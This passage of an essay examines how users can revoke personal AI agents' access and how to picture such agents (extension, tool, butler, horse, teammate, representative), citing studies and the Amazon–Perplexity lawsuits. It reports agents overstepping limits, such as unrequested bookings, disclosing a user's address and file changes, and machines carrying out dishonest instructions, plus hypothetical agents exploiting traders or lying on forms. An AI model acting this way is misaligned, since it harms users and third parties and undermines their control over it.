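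Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool after public complaints. Its terms also include a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store users' material and train models on it, according to The AI Downside. Under those terms, a user can revoke the agent's access to her mailbox but not the company's permission to use what it has already copied.

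After disconnecting Instinct, Vo could have tested whether it still had access by emailing herself an unusual phrase and asking the agent to find it. If the agent found the new message, it could still reach her mailbox. If it found only older messages, it was probably working from copies. A failed search wouldn't prove that access had ended, since the agent might not have looked properly.

The copies of personal data an agent keeps affect the user's control as well as their privacy. An agent that has kept the traveller's passport number and home address can still enter them in a form or tell them to a stranger, as Muse did with Robb's address, even if it has lost access to every account.

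The AEPD guide explains that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and removing a connected app have different effects. It advises people to use the service's own controls rather than rely on asking the assistant to forget. Even then, the company may keep data for other purposes, such as security logs, or under a court order. Users can invoke their legal rights to see this data and have it erased, though the guide warns that data used to develop AI models may be hard to remove.

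Information also stays with the shops and booking sites that the agent used, and the user has to ask each one to delete it. For the Lisbon trip, that could mean the airline, the hotel, a booking site and whoever runs the sub-agents. The traveller probably wants to keep some of this data, such as the receipts for her expense claim, so she should save those before she asks anyone to delete the rest.

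### Making less to revoke

Withdrawing an agent's permissions takes less work when it has fewer of them. In a guide published on October 27, 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) advised users to avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand how far it reaches. The headline of Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) gives the advice against permanent authorizations without this exception.

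*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) recommends giving an agent read-only access, and access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account where the service permits this. It advises users to review their connections regularly and whenever the agent gains new functions, because an old connection may then allow more than they originally approved. The last of its ten recommendations is to learn how to halt the agent and revoke its access before the need arises.

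Regular reviews are sensible, but they work only if the user remembers to do them and reads the list carefully. People may give a routine check little attention, as approval requests show. An expiry date needs the user's attention only once, when they grant the permission. Suppose someone connects an account for an errand once a month and forgets to disconnect it a third of the time. After two years, eight forgotten connections are still open. If each connection expired after 30 days, there would usually be no more than one.

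Expiry makes forgetting less dangerous, because a permission that the user forgets to renew ends, and she can grant it again. Short permissions therefore suit errands, but an agent that watches for flight changes would miss last-minute ones if its access expired the night before the flight. Fixed intervals can also add renewal requests, which the user may approve as carelessly as any others.

For the Lisbon trip, it would be better to tie the expiry date to the task. The agent could lose access to the card once it has paid for the flight and the hotel, and to the mailbox and calendar the day after she gets home. She would still have to write to the hotel about next year's room.

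## The agent as an extension of its user

Suppose the agent accepts the hotel's offer of a room for next year just before the traveller's message arrives. She can explain that the agent no longer had permission to book for her, but that explanation assumes they are separate parties. On the extension view, the agent is part of her, so she accepted the room herself and can only tell the hotel that she has changed her mind.

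### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Calling an agent an extension of its user can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the agent lets her do more, as a crane does for a builder. Few people would dispute this, and OpenAI's slogan that dots are "an extension of you" may mean only this. A stronger claim is that the user experiences the agent's actions as her own. The strongest is that the agent is part of her, so its actions are hers whether or not she feels that they are.

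Few researchers argue outright that an agent becomes part of its user. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, a theoretical paper, argues that a well-personalized AI can stop feeling like something the user acts through, much as a typist feels that she is expressing a thought and not commanding her fingers. This is a claim about experience, and the paper explicitly denies that the AI becomes part of the user's legal or metaphysical person.

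Research on human-computer interaction more often describes AI in other ways. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review published in October, covers papers that link some aspect of the self, such as identity or agency, to AI systems people use directly. The reviewers searched 12 conference series and three journals in July 2025 and found 325 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they kept 102 papers, nearly 70% of them from 2024 and 2025. One reviewer read and coded every paper, and all three met weekly for 11 weeks to refine the categories. They found four ways of relating AI to the self.

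| How the paper treats the AI | What the AI does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded cognitive tool | Helps with reasoning or work while staying outside the user's identity | 69 |
| Collaborative partner | Creates or develops something together with the user | 88 |
| Intimate mirror | Reflects the user's feelings, memories or views back to her | 54 |
| Representative extension | Speaks or acts for the user among other people | 24 |

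A paper could fall into several categories, so the numbers add up to more than 102. Fewer than a quarter of the papers treat AI as a representative extension, and even those don't necessarily hold that the AI is part of the person. The reviewers relied on their own interpretation to categorize the papers and didn't measure how often different coders would have agreed.

The examples of representative extensions also mostly speak for people, through college essays, replies to online hate, or simulations of the dead, which is different from spending a user's money. In a study of tools for answering online hate, participants wanted one that could "write a response EXACTLY LIKE I WOULD". The reviewers cite the same study as evidence that people often left responsibility for confronting hate to the chatbot. People can evidently want an AI to sound exactly like them and still let it take over their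 duties.

The reviewers also distinguish what a system does from how close it feels to the user. In one study, people experienced letters from their "future self" as representations of themselves, but often saw chat-based agents as friends or counsellors. The reviewers' scale of closeness runs from "separated" to "merged", where the boundary between person and AI disappears. They found little research on the merged end, which includes AI clones that act in a person's place.

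### Avatars that decide and speak

In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu and colleagues want an avatar to put the user's way of thinking into a lasting digital form that can act. It would have "clones" for work, errands and social life, all sharing one model of the user's identity. To build that model, the system would have to learn how she reasons and anticipate her intentions without instructions at every step.

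The four levels of autonomy run from L0 to L3. An L0 avatar automates fragments of a task, while an L1 avatar carries out longer tasks and the user steers the key decisions. An L2 avatar makes routine decisions, and the user steps in at a few checkpoints. An L3 avatar manages a delegated area alone. The same avatar can be at different levels in different areas, such as L3 for restaurant bookings and L1 for investments, and the user can revoke the delegation at any level.

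Wu and colleagues propose to measure progress with an Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = *U* − *λP*

Here *U* is the value the avatar delivers minus its running costs, scaled to between −1 and 1. *P* is the human effort of overseeing it, relative to the effort of doing the task without it, and *λ* is the weight given to that effort. Suppose *λ* is 0.5. An avatar that arranges an excellent trip (*U* = 0.8) but takes 60% as much effort to oversee as arranging the trip alone scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. One that arranges a decent trip (*U* = 0.6) for 10% of the effort scores higher, at 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55.

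The index captures the point of delegating, which is to save effort. But it has no separate term for control, which Wu and colleagues want avatars to preserve. If the traveller's avatar asks whether she wants to join a conference panel, her decision adds to *P*. The avatar scores better by accepting for her, unless her displeasure lowers *U* enough to outweigh the effort saved.

Their safety proposals also fit poorly with the idea that the avatar is part of the user. Payment would stay in escrow until the avatar had delivered, its provider could post collateral, and the user could buy insurance against the avatar misreading her intentions. These arrangements are sensible between a customer and a supplier, but they treat the avatar as a separate party.

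Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026) use ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype, in *Is it Me?* to study how users experience an agent as an extension of themselves. The user answers a virtual character's question aloud. Software transcribes her answer, a language model rewrites it, and her avatar speaks the new version in either a copy of her voice or a robotic one. She can move the avatar's arms, and she watches it from outside so that she can follow what it does without having to intervene constantly.

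ProxyMe is designed to change what the user says without asking her to approve each change. Its designers want to know whether she still feels the words are hers, but they haven't run the main study yet. They plan to have each participant discuss moral dilemmas under six conditions, which combine two voices with three kinds of content. The avatar will repeat the participant's point, improve on it, or argue for the opposite conclusion.

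The reversed argument should be the most informative. If hearing an argument against their own view in their own voice makes people feel like its author, that feeling is poor evidence that they hold the view. The prototype's avatar is also slow, taking about 11.6 seconds to respond, 7.5 of them to generate the voice. Its designers worry that long delays will make it feel like outside automation, and hope to hide the wait in the normal rhythm of a conversation.

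### The argument in four steps

A defender of the boldest claim could argue as follows:

1. A device is part of a person if it is reliably available, she trusts it, and it carries her aims.
2. A well-personalized agent meets these conditions.
3. So what the agent does is the user's own doing.
4. So the user should control the agent by setting its aims, and other people should treat the agent as they would treat her.

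*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, describes two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook. It plays this role because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and accepts its contents without question. They add that Otto wrote the address down because he had already accepted it, but they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

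Their conditions do not include carrying a person's aims. The argument needs this addition to extend from memory to action, and *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* makes a similar addition. The AI must reliably enact the user's intentions, she must endorse its actions automatically but be able to withdraw that endorsement, and its actions must feel like what she would have done.

### A notebook doesn't book hotels

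Otto's notebook gives him an address, but Otto decides to go to the museum. A notebook that worked like a personal agent might find that the museum was crowded and buy him a ticket to a different one. Even if the address is part of Otto's mind, it doesn't follow that the choice to switch museums would be his.

At the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers went beyond memory. They suggested that an extended mind implies an extended self, and that a secretary or accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. But a secretary who remembers her employer's appointments also acts on her own. If she cancels one because she finds the visitor rude, her employer didn't cancel it, however much of his memory she holds. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* likewise concedes that the extended mind doesn't by itself show that agency or responsibility extends in the same way.

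The argument may still succeed for part of a personal agent. The traveller's agent might keep a list noting that she prefers aisle seats and can't sleep near a busy street. If she wrote the list, relies on it and can always consult it, it closely resembles Otto's notebook. The agent's choice of a non-refundable fare is different, because nothing on the list settles whether to take that risk.

### Whose aims does the agent carry?

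Otto trusts what is written in his notebook without checking it. If that kind of trust helps make a device part of someone, an agent comes closer to being part of its user every time she approves a request without reading it. It is odd for inattention to have this effect, because agents sometimes exceed their authority, and a user who doesn't read their requests may approve actions she would otherwise have refused.

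Letting the user withdraw her endorsement helps only if something prompts her to do so. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* suggests that high stakes or an obvious mismatch could interrupt that endorsement. When an agent reads private letters unnecessarily, she gets neither prompt, since she may never see it happen.

An agent's maker also directs what it does. When a user asks the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find an item, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. A maker can also replace the model or change which actions need approval, and the user may notice only when her agent starts behaving differently.

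Like a personal agent, a powered prosthetic hand may run its maker's software, so a device can depend on a company and still be part of a person. But while the hand's software turns the wearer's signals into a grip, the agent's software chooses what to buy, and its maker may gain from the choice.

A close match between an agent and its user doesn't show whose aims the agent serves. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) start from the view that a self is formed by its relations with people and things. An assistant that suggests replies, picks destinations and makes reservations helps create the situations in which its user then acts. They conclude that even an assistant that stays within its user's expectations may help to shape them.

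The mathematics in *Avatar Intelligence* has the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues expect the user and the avatar to change together, and they require the distance between the avatar's model and the user to stay below a limit, *D* ≤ *δ*. Suppose the traveller rates her tolerance for early flights at 2 out of 10 and her avatar puts it at 6, a distance of 4. If the avatar corrects its estimate to 3, the distance falls to 1. It also falls to 1 if the avatar keeps booking early flights until she gets used to them and her rating rises to 5. The measured distance is the same in both cases, although only the first change made the avatar more faithful to the person who delegated to it.

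### Part of a person, but her act?

Even if an agent were part of its user, its actions wouldn't automatically be hers. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and her leg kicks, the leg is part of her, but she didn't kick. To count as her act, the movement must come from her in the right way, for example because she intended it. So the third step doesn't follow from the first two. In the ghost experiment, people who pressed the space bar mostly didn't judge that they had caused the random move that followed, which suggests that they make a similar distinction.

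On the extension view, an agent also cannot exceed its authority. If Instinct was part of Jason Yeh, then Yeh himself made the restaurant booking he had never asked for, and he has no grounds to complain about Instinct. His complaint makes sense only if Instinct was separate from him and did more than he had asked.

The law of agency has its own version of the extension view. It often holds principals responsible for what their agents do, and lawyers used to explain this by treating the two as one person. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, called this identity a fiction in his 1891 essay *Agency*. He traced it to Roman households, whose heads answered for what their slaves did. In his account, lawyers kept extending the fiction logically until the results became too unjust, then used common sense to limit it.

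Principals can still be held responsible if Holmes's criticism is right. A principal may have to answer for an agent because she chose him, put him to work and stood to gain from it, and none of these reasons requires treating the two as one person. Treating them as separate also protects her, because she can instruct the agent, dismiss him, and seek compensation when he exceeds his authority.

### A dial between accuracy and profit

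Defenders of the extension view might say that it would at least make people more responsible, since they couldn't blame the machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies of cheating, with more than 8,000 participants, that show why this matters. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned more money. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others directed a machine to report for them by writing rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

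About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules for the machine and 12% to 16% when they used the dial. To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, they could get much the same effect by turning it towards profit, without spelling out the lie.

People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the machines carried out fully dishonest instructions more readily than people did, as *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* also notes. A human agent who refuses to lie gives the principal a chance to reconsider, which is lost when a machine complies.

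Participants cheated much more through the machine, which suggests that they did not regard its reports as entirely their own. They seem to have felt less responsible for a lie that they had only made likely. But the machine in these experiments knew nothing about the participant and did one simple task, so people may feel differently about a personal agent that has handled their affairs for a year.

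*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* predicts that they will, though the result may be no better. It describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent starts to exploit less-informed traders in thinly traded securities. She can see the trades, but they look like her own clever strategy, so it doesn't occur to her to stop them. The people with the dial may have had the opposite problem, cheating because the machine's lie didn't feel enough like their own.

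The investor is an invented example, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. A test would have to vary how well the agent imitates its user, then measure how responsible she feels and how soon she overrules it. Until someone runs such a test, there is little reason to expect users to supervise an agent better because it feels like part of them.

The experiments also count against giving the user control over aims alone, because that is the control the dial gave people. Suppose the traveller tells her agent to get the lowest possible fare, and it claims a student discount she isn't entitled to, though she never told it to lie. A rule against false statements, or a chance to see the form before the agent submits it, would give her control over a step that the aim doesn't specify.

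### Amazon's two answers

Perplexity argued that a user's shopping agent has the same permissions as the person directing it, according to National Technology News' *Amazon Sends Cease And Desist To Perplexity*. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome, identify its agents openly, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store.

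Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026), and cancelled it on August 4.

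The appeals court's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports the court's holding that Comet's assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The court therefore concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

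This sounds like the extension view but gives it little support, because using a tool doesn't make it part of the user. The court decided who entered Amazon's computers but did not decide who chose a particular product once inside. Perplexity argued that the assistant was more like a browser filling in an address, while Amazon argued that it went beyond that, and the court declined to settle the dispute.

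The ruling is also narrow because Comet runs on the user's own computer. Muse, Grok Bot and dots run in the cloud, so a company's computer may request a web page while the user is asleep. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent that contacts a website's servers without going through the user's device may get a different result.

On September 10, the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court had warned in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Consumer choice is a good reason to let people shop through agents, whether an agent is an extension of the user or something separate that the user has chosen.

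The court also left Amazon free to enforce its own terms of service. Amazon relied on those terms when it began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling relied on a description of how Comet works, so it would be weaker if that description were wrong.

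Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since agents bypass its personalized shopping pages. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising.

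A court has treated the user as the one who enters the store, but the store still turns her agent away. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon claims a right to know and control who is accessing its private servers. If the agent is an extension of its user, Amazon already knows who that is, because the customer is signed in. But a store may reasonably want to know whether a person or software is operating her account, since software may make different mistakes, and much faster.

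The extension view could also hurt the user. Muse users saw a message on Amazon that an unauthorized agent's access violated terms customers had agreed to. If the agent's browsing is the customer's own, the customer is the one breaking those terms. The appeals court also worried that a broad reading of the hacking law could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser.

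### The people on the other side

Most people who deal with a personal agent have less power than Amazon. The man who bought Matt Robb's keyboard through Robb's agent, Muse, thought he was writing to Robb. If he had known that software was answering, he might have asked to confirm the late-night visit with Robb himself. Treating the agent as Robb would have removed the buyer's reason to ask.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but come to involve others. It includes only studies that described a risk, so it can't show how often such assistants cause trouble. The risks include revealing one person's stored data to another, drawing sensitive conclusions about people who never used the assistant, and mistaking someone else's speech for the user's instructions.

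The last of these is especially awkward for the extension view. Suppose the traveller's sister says "just cancel the flight" during a conversation in the kitchen, and the agent cancels it. The agent is supposed to pursue the traveller's aims, but it has acted on her sister's words. If its actions are the traveller's own, then the traveller has cancelled a flight she wanted to take.

A user's mailbox and calendar also contain other people's messages and plans. An employee who tells the traveller about an illness has confided in her, and may not want a company's software to store the message and use it to schedule meetings. The extension view obscures this difference, because if the agent is part of her, telling it is the same as telling her. Even the designers of avatars keep some separation between avatar and user. When two avatars arrange a meeting, Wu and colleagues want them to reveal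 no more of their users' preferences than the negotiation requires, and to check with their users if they can't find a suitable time.

### Taking off a prosthesis

A more direct objection to the extension view is that the traveller can dismiss her agent, and it seems odd to say that she could dismiss part of herself. If this objection is right, the revocable avatar that Wu and colleagues propose could never be part of its user.

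Something removable can still be part of a person while she uses it, so an agent's revocability doesn't by itself show that the agent isn't part of its user. A prosthetic leg can be part of someone who takes it off every night, and some people would be far more upset to lose a prosthesis than a tooth. "The Extended Mind" treats Otto's notebook as part of his mind, although he can leave it at home or replace it when it is full.

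Revoking an agent's authority is quite unlike taking off a prosthetic leg. An agent could go on acting without its user, so she has to withdraw the permission she gave it and warn others that it no longer represents her. The owner of a prosthetic leg doesn't have to do either, because she never gave it permission to walk and it can't walk without her.

The list of her seats and sleeping habits is more like the leg, since it does nothing by itself. When she dismisses the agent, she may want to keep the list and use it with another agent. A company that deleted the list or refused to hand it over would be taking away something she relied on to remember, even if she was glad to be rid of the agent.

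## Tool, servant, teammate, representative: other ways to picture the agent

If the agent isn't part of the traveller, she needs some other way of thinking about it. People have compared such software to dishwashers, butlers, horses, colleagues and lawyers. Each comparison implies something about who decides, how the user takes back control and who answers for mistakes. Suppose the agent books her a non-refundable room an hour from the conference. She will probably wonder what she set wrong if she thinks of it as a tool, but she is more likely to wonder why it picked that hotel if she thinks of it as a colleague.

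### Four kinds of tool

Shneiderman, who argued against Maes's software agents in 1997, still wants people to think of AI as a tool. *Why we need human-centered AI* (The Next Web, 2022) describes four metaphors that his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) offers designers. A supertool is AI that a person operates through controls, such as sliders for choosing music. A tele-bot, such as a surgical robot, carries out a person's commands at a distance. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher or a pacemaker, does a fixed job by itself once someone has set it. A control center lets people supervise a largely automatic system through detailed displays, feedback on each action and a record they can check afterwards.

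Shneiderman's slides quote a line about the da Vinci surgical robot: "Robots don't perform surgery. Your surgeon performs surgery with da Vinci". The surgeon decides, can stop at any moment and has to answer for the operation. Picturing the robot as a tool works because the surgeon guides the instruments, but the traveller didn't guide the agent towards the distant hotel.

A personal agent is most like a control center, because its user can check a log, such as Muse's, and change what the agent can access. The comparison is imperfect because a control center has staff who watch the displays, and people delegate errands so that they don't have to keep watching.

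In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) recounts an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. Shneiderman had written that only people have goals and intentions, that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" causes misconceptions. Shah agreed about what the systems are but thought "just a tool" might understate what they do, and that "supertool" captured it better. Shah argued that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency.

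So they agree that the software has no intentions, and disagree mainly about how much that matters. It matters little to the traveller, because the software can still choose her hotel.

Shneiderman's remedy is a panel of checkboxes and menus beside the text box. For the Lisbon trip, it might offer "refundable only" and a maximum distance from the conference, which could have prevented the bad booking. Shneiderman also expects such panels to make users' responsibility clearer, though he reports no trial of one. A panel can only show choices its designers thought of. Shneiderman suggests AI could set the defaults, but then whoever designs those defaults influences every choice the traveller doesn't change.

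Rosenberg (2026), chief scientist at the company Unanimous AI, objects more broadly, calling the "just a tool" view naive. A bicycle amplifies its rider's effort and leaves the rider to steer, but a conversational agent also influences its user, and can watch how she reacts and adjust what it tells her. She may not know whether she, the agent or the company is in control, and a sponsor may have paid for the advice. Rosenberg is mostly predicting what assistants in glasses and earbuds will do, and offers no evidence that they already do it. But the same thing could happen with a booking. If a hotel chain pays the agent's maker for referrals, a traveller who thinks of the agent as her tool may blame her own instructions for a poor recommendation that the chain paid for.

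A defender of the tool picture can fairly reply that a rigged taxi meter is still a tool, and nobody blames the passenger. The objection is therefore to calling the agent "just" a tool. Thinking of the agent as a tool doesn't excuse its maker, but it does little to make the user suspect that the maker has interests of its own.

### Butlers and horses

Many people picture an AI agent as something like a butler or a travel agent. In *Quiet, My Exoself*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines four relationships with an AI that is always on. In one, the AI is a hired assistant or counsellor that sees everything its user does, but "you both know who is king". In another, it is a guardian whose judgement the user often trusts over her own. Kelly adds that the relationships can overlap, so a user might have an assistant for hotels and a guardian for money.

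An employer tells her butler what she wants and leaves the details to him. She can give him a new order or dismiss him. He answers to her, and she often has to answer to other people for what he does at work. Comparing an agent to a human worker also helps convey its limits. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* that people expect an administrative assistant to know their calendar but not recipes.

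The servant comparison is less helpful for thinking about initiative. A good butler anticipates what his employer wants, so an agent that books a restaurant without being asked seems attentive, when it may have exceeded its authority. A butler has usually had years to learn which liberties his employer welcomes, and he risks his job if he guesses wrong.

The horse and rider is a better picture of control that varies from moment to moment. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed it in 2003 as a model for automated vehicles. A rider can direct the horse closely with a tight rein, or loosen the rein and attend to something else while the horse finds its own way and avoids obstacles. The rider can tighten the rein again at any time, and nobody holds the horse responsible for damage it causes.

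Permission settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" resemble a rein of adjustable length. The comparison is imperfect because a rider feels the horse turn, whereas the traveller is in a meeting while her agent works on a distant machine. She may first learn what it did from a booking confirmation.

### Teammates

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the teammate picture to J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 that people would think with computers as they do with colleagues. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described computers as a way to augment human intellect, which is closer to Shneiderman's view.

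Teammates share decisions, and usually neither can dismiss the other. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay that preceded the book, Shneiderman (2021) calls pictures of a human hand shaking a robot hand misguided and rejects visions of machines that "relieve us of our roles and responsibilities in daily tasks". He worries that people who see a machine as a partner will lose track of their own responsibilities.

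In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), an interview study of designers and developers, one participant said that once a language model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Other participants found the teammate picture useful for brainstorming, where a person still judges the ideas afterwards. The traveller could likewise treat her agent as a partner while they discuss which part of Lisbon to stay in, but not when it is time to pay.

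Defenders of the teammate picture think its critics have misread it. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), most researchers don't share the tool view, and opponents of that view complain that it confuses "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A search dog, for example, works with its handler on a shared problem without having a vote. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts both pictures, describing AI as "tool + collaborator" on condition that people keep leadership and final authority. That would leave the traveller in charge, but only because of the condition, which isn't part of the idea of a collaborator.

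*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether calling AI an employee changes how people check its work. The study analysed how 813 managers reviewed five documents that contained errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. Across the whole sample, the label made no clear difference.

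The framing did matter to managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their organizational charts. In an earlier survey, 23% of managers said their organizations did this. Among these managers, those who thought they were checking ALEX-3's work scored about 16% lower at finding errors than those who thought they had used a tool. About 72% asked for a further review, compared with 50% of the tool group. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Attributing the work to a named human employee had no such effect on accuracy.

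The subgroup was small, probably about 60 managers for each version. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In one, managers had only "recently started using" the tool, while in the other they had supervised ALEX-3 for six months. Some managers may have relaxed because ALEX-3 seemed more established.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a mistake made by a two-member team at a bank, without being told which member was at fault. They held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. Apparently this was because they thought the AI had less autonomy, and they did it even when they imagined being the human member.

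Both results can be right, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with a tool. People may blame an AI coworker less than a human one but more than a tool. If perceived autonomy is the reason, people may also more readily blame agents that visibly act on their own.

Blaming the agent achieves little. Matthew Kropp, who worked on the experiment with Wiles, told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired" and that a person has to be responsible. The traveller can dismiss her agent, but doing so won't cover the cost of a second hotel room.

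### Representatives who owe loyalty

A lawyer or an estate agent represents a client under the same law of agency that would govern a human assistant. The client sets limits on the representative's authority and can withdraw it, and the representative answers to her for carelessness or disloyalty.

This picture adds a duty of loyalty. The law treats such representatives as fiduciaries, who must act for the client's benefit and not their own. They must avoid conflicts of interest or get her informed consent to them. If a hotel secretly pays a travel agent to recommend it, the client can usually claim the payment, even if the room was good and the price was fair. The duty of loyalty directly addresses Rosenberg's worry about who is steering, which the other pictures mostly leave out.

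But loyalty alone doesn't give the client control. A trustee owes loyalty to the person whose money he manages, but that person usually can't tell him what to buy or dismiss him at will. A personal agent modelled on a trustee could overrule its user for her own good. The traveller needs a representative who is loyal and also follows her instructions.

| Picture | Who decides | How the user takes back control | Who answers for the distant hotel |
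|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, through its controls | She switches it off | The user, or the maker if the tool was faulty |
| Butler | The user sets the task, and he settles the details | She gives a new order or dismisses him | The user to outsiders, the butler to her |
| Horse | Rider and horse, in proportions the rider can change | She tightens the rein | The rider |
| Teammate | Both | Unclear without a further rule | Unclear |
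| Representative | The user sets the limits, and the representative judges within them for her benefit | She withdraws the authority and tells others | The user to the hotel, the representative to her |

Picturing the agent as a representative gives the fullest answers, but software can't owe a duty or hand back a secret commission. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in ways their users don't want. The company behind an agent does have interests, and it can pay compensation, so it would make sense to treat the software as a tool and expect loyalty from the company. Even a well-meaning company would sometimes find it hard to be loyal to every user, for example when two of them want the last cheap seat to Lisbon.

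### What a metaphor changes

These pictures matter partly because people take notice of them. In a study by Khadpe and colleagues, 140 people planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. Some read that it was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was modelled after a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and some read no description. Trained workers secretly typed the answers without knowing how the chatbot had been described.

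Before using the chatbot, participants who had read one of the two competent descriptions expected it to be more usable than those who had read the toddler or teenager description did (3.10 out of 5 compared with 2.41). After using it, they rated it lower than the other group did (3.58 compared with 4.02). They were also less willing to keep using it (3.42 compared with 4.25), apparently because it had less room to exceed their expectations. In another study, however, people were more eager to try a system that sounded competent and warm. A company therefore has a reason to advertise its assistant as highly competent, even if some customers end up disappointed.

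Those ratings measure satisfaction, not careful supervision. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring supervision in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. But viewers of the tool video trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31 out of 7).

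In a follow-up with 604 people, those who had seen the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This suggests that calling AI a tool may not be enough to keep people alert, and that explaining how the software works may help more. However, the participants only answered factual questions, and none had given a system access to their money.

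People also have their own metaphors for AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including tool, brain, god and thief. By the researchers' measures, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over that period. The metaphors and the attitudes they expressed accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But people who already distrust AI may be more inclined to call it a thief, so this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. The survey also predates the personal agents of 2026, which give people new reasons to see software as someone acting for them.

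### Companions with a life of their own

A user who sees her agent as an independent being might feel she has no right to overrule it. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions that remember, wake on a timer and use tools. Nine regarded their companions as romantic partners.

One participant set a timer to wake her companion and let it decide what to do once awake. Once, it looked up a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She knew that the waking was programmed, but saw the search as "something he decided at that moment".

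The women still set limits on their companions. One required confirmation before her companion spent money on takeaway food and said "Otherwise, he can act freely". Another let hers write whatever it liked, but told it to delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. A third reduced her companion's access to read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. So a user can let an agent act independently and still keep the power to revoke its authority, much as an employer can respect an employee's judgement and still end the job.

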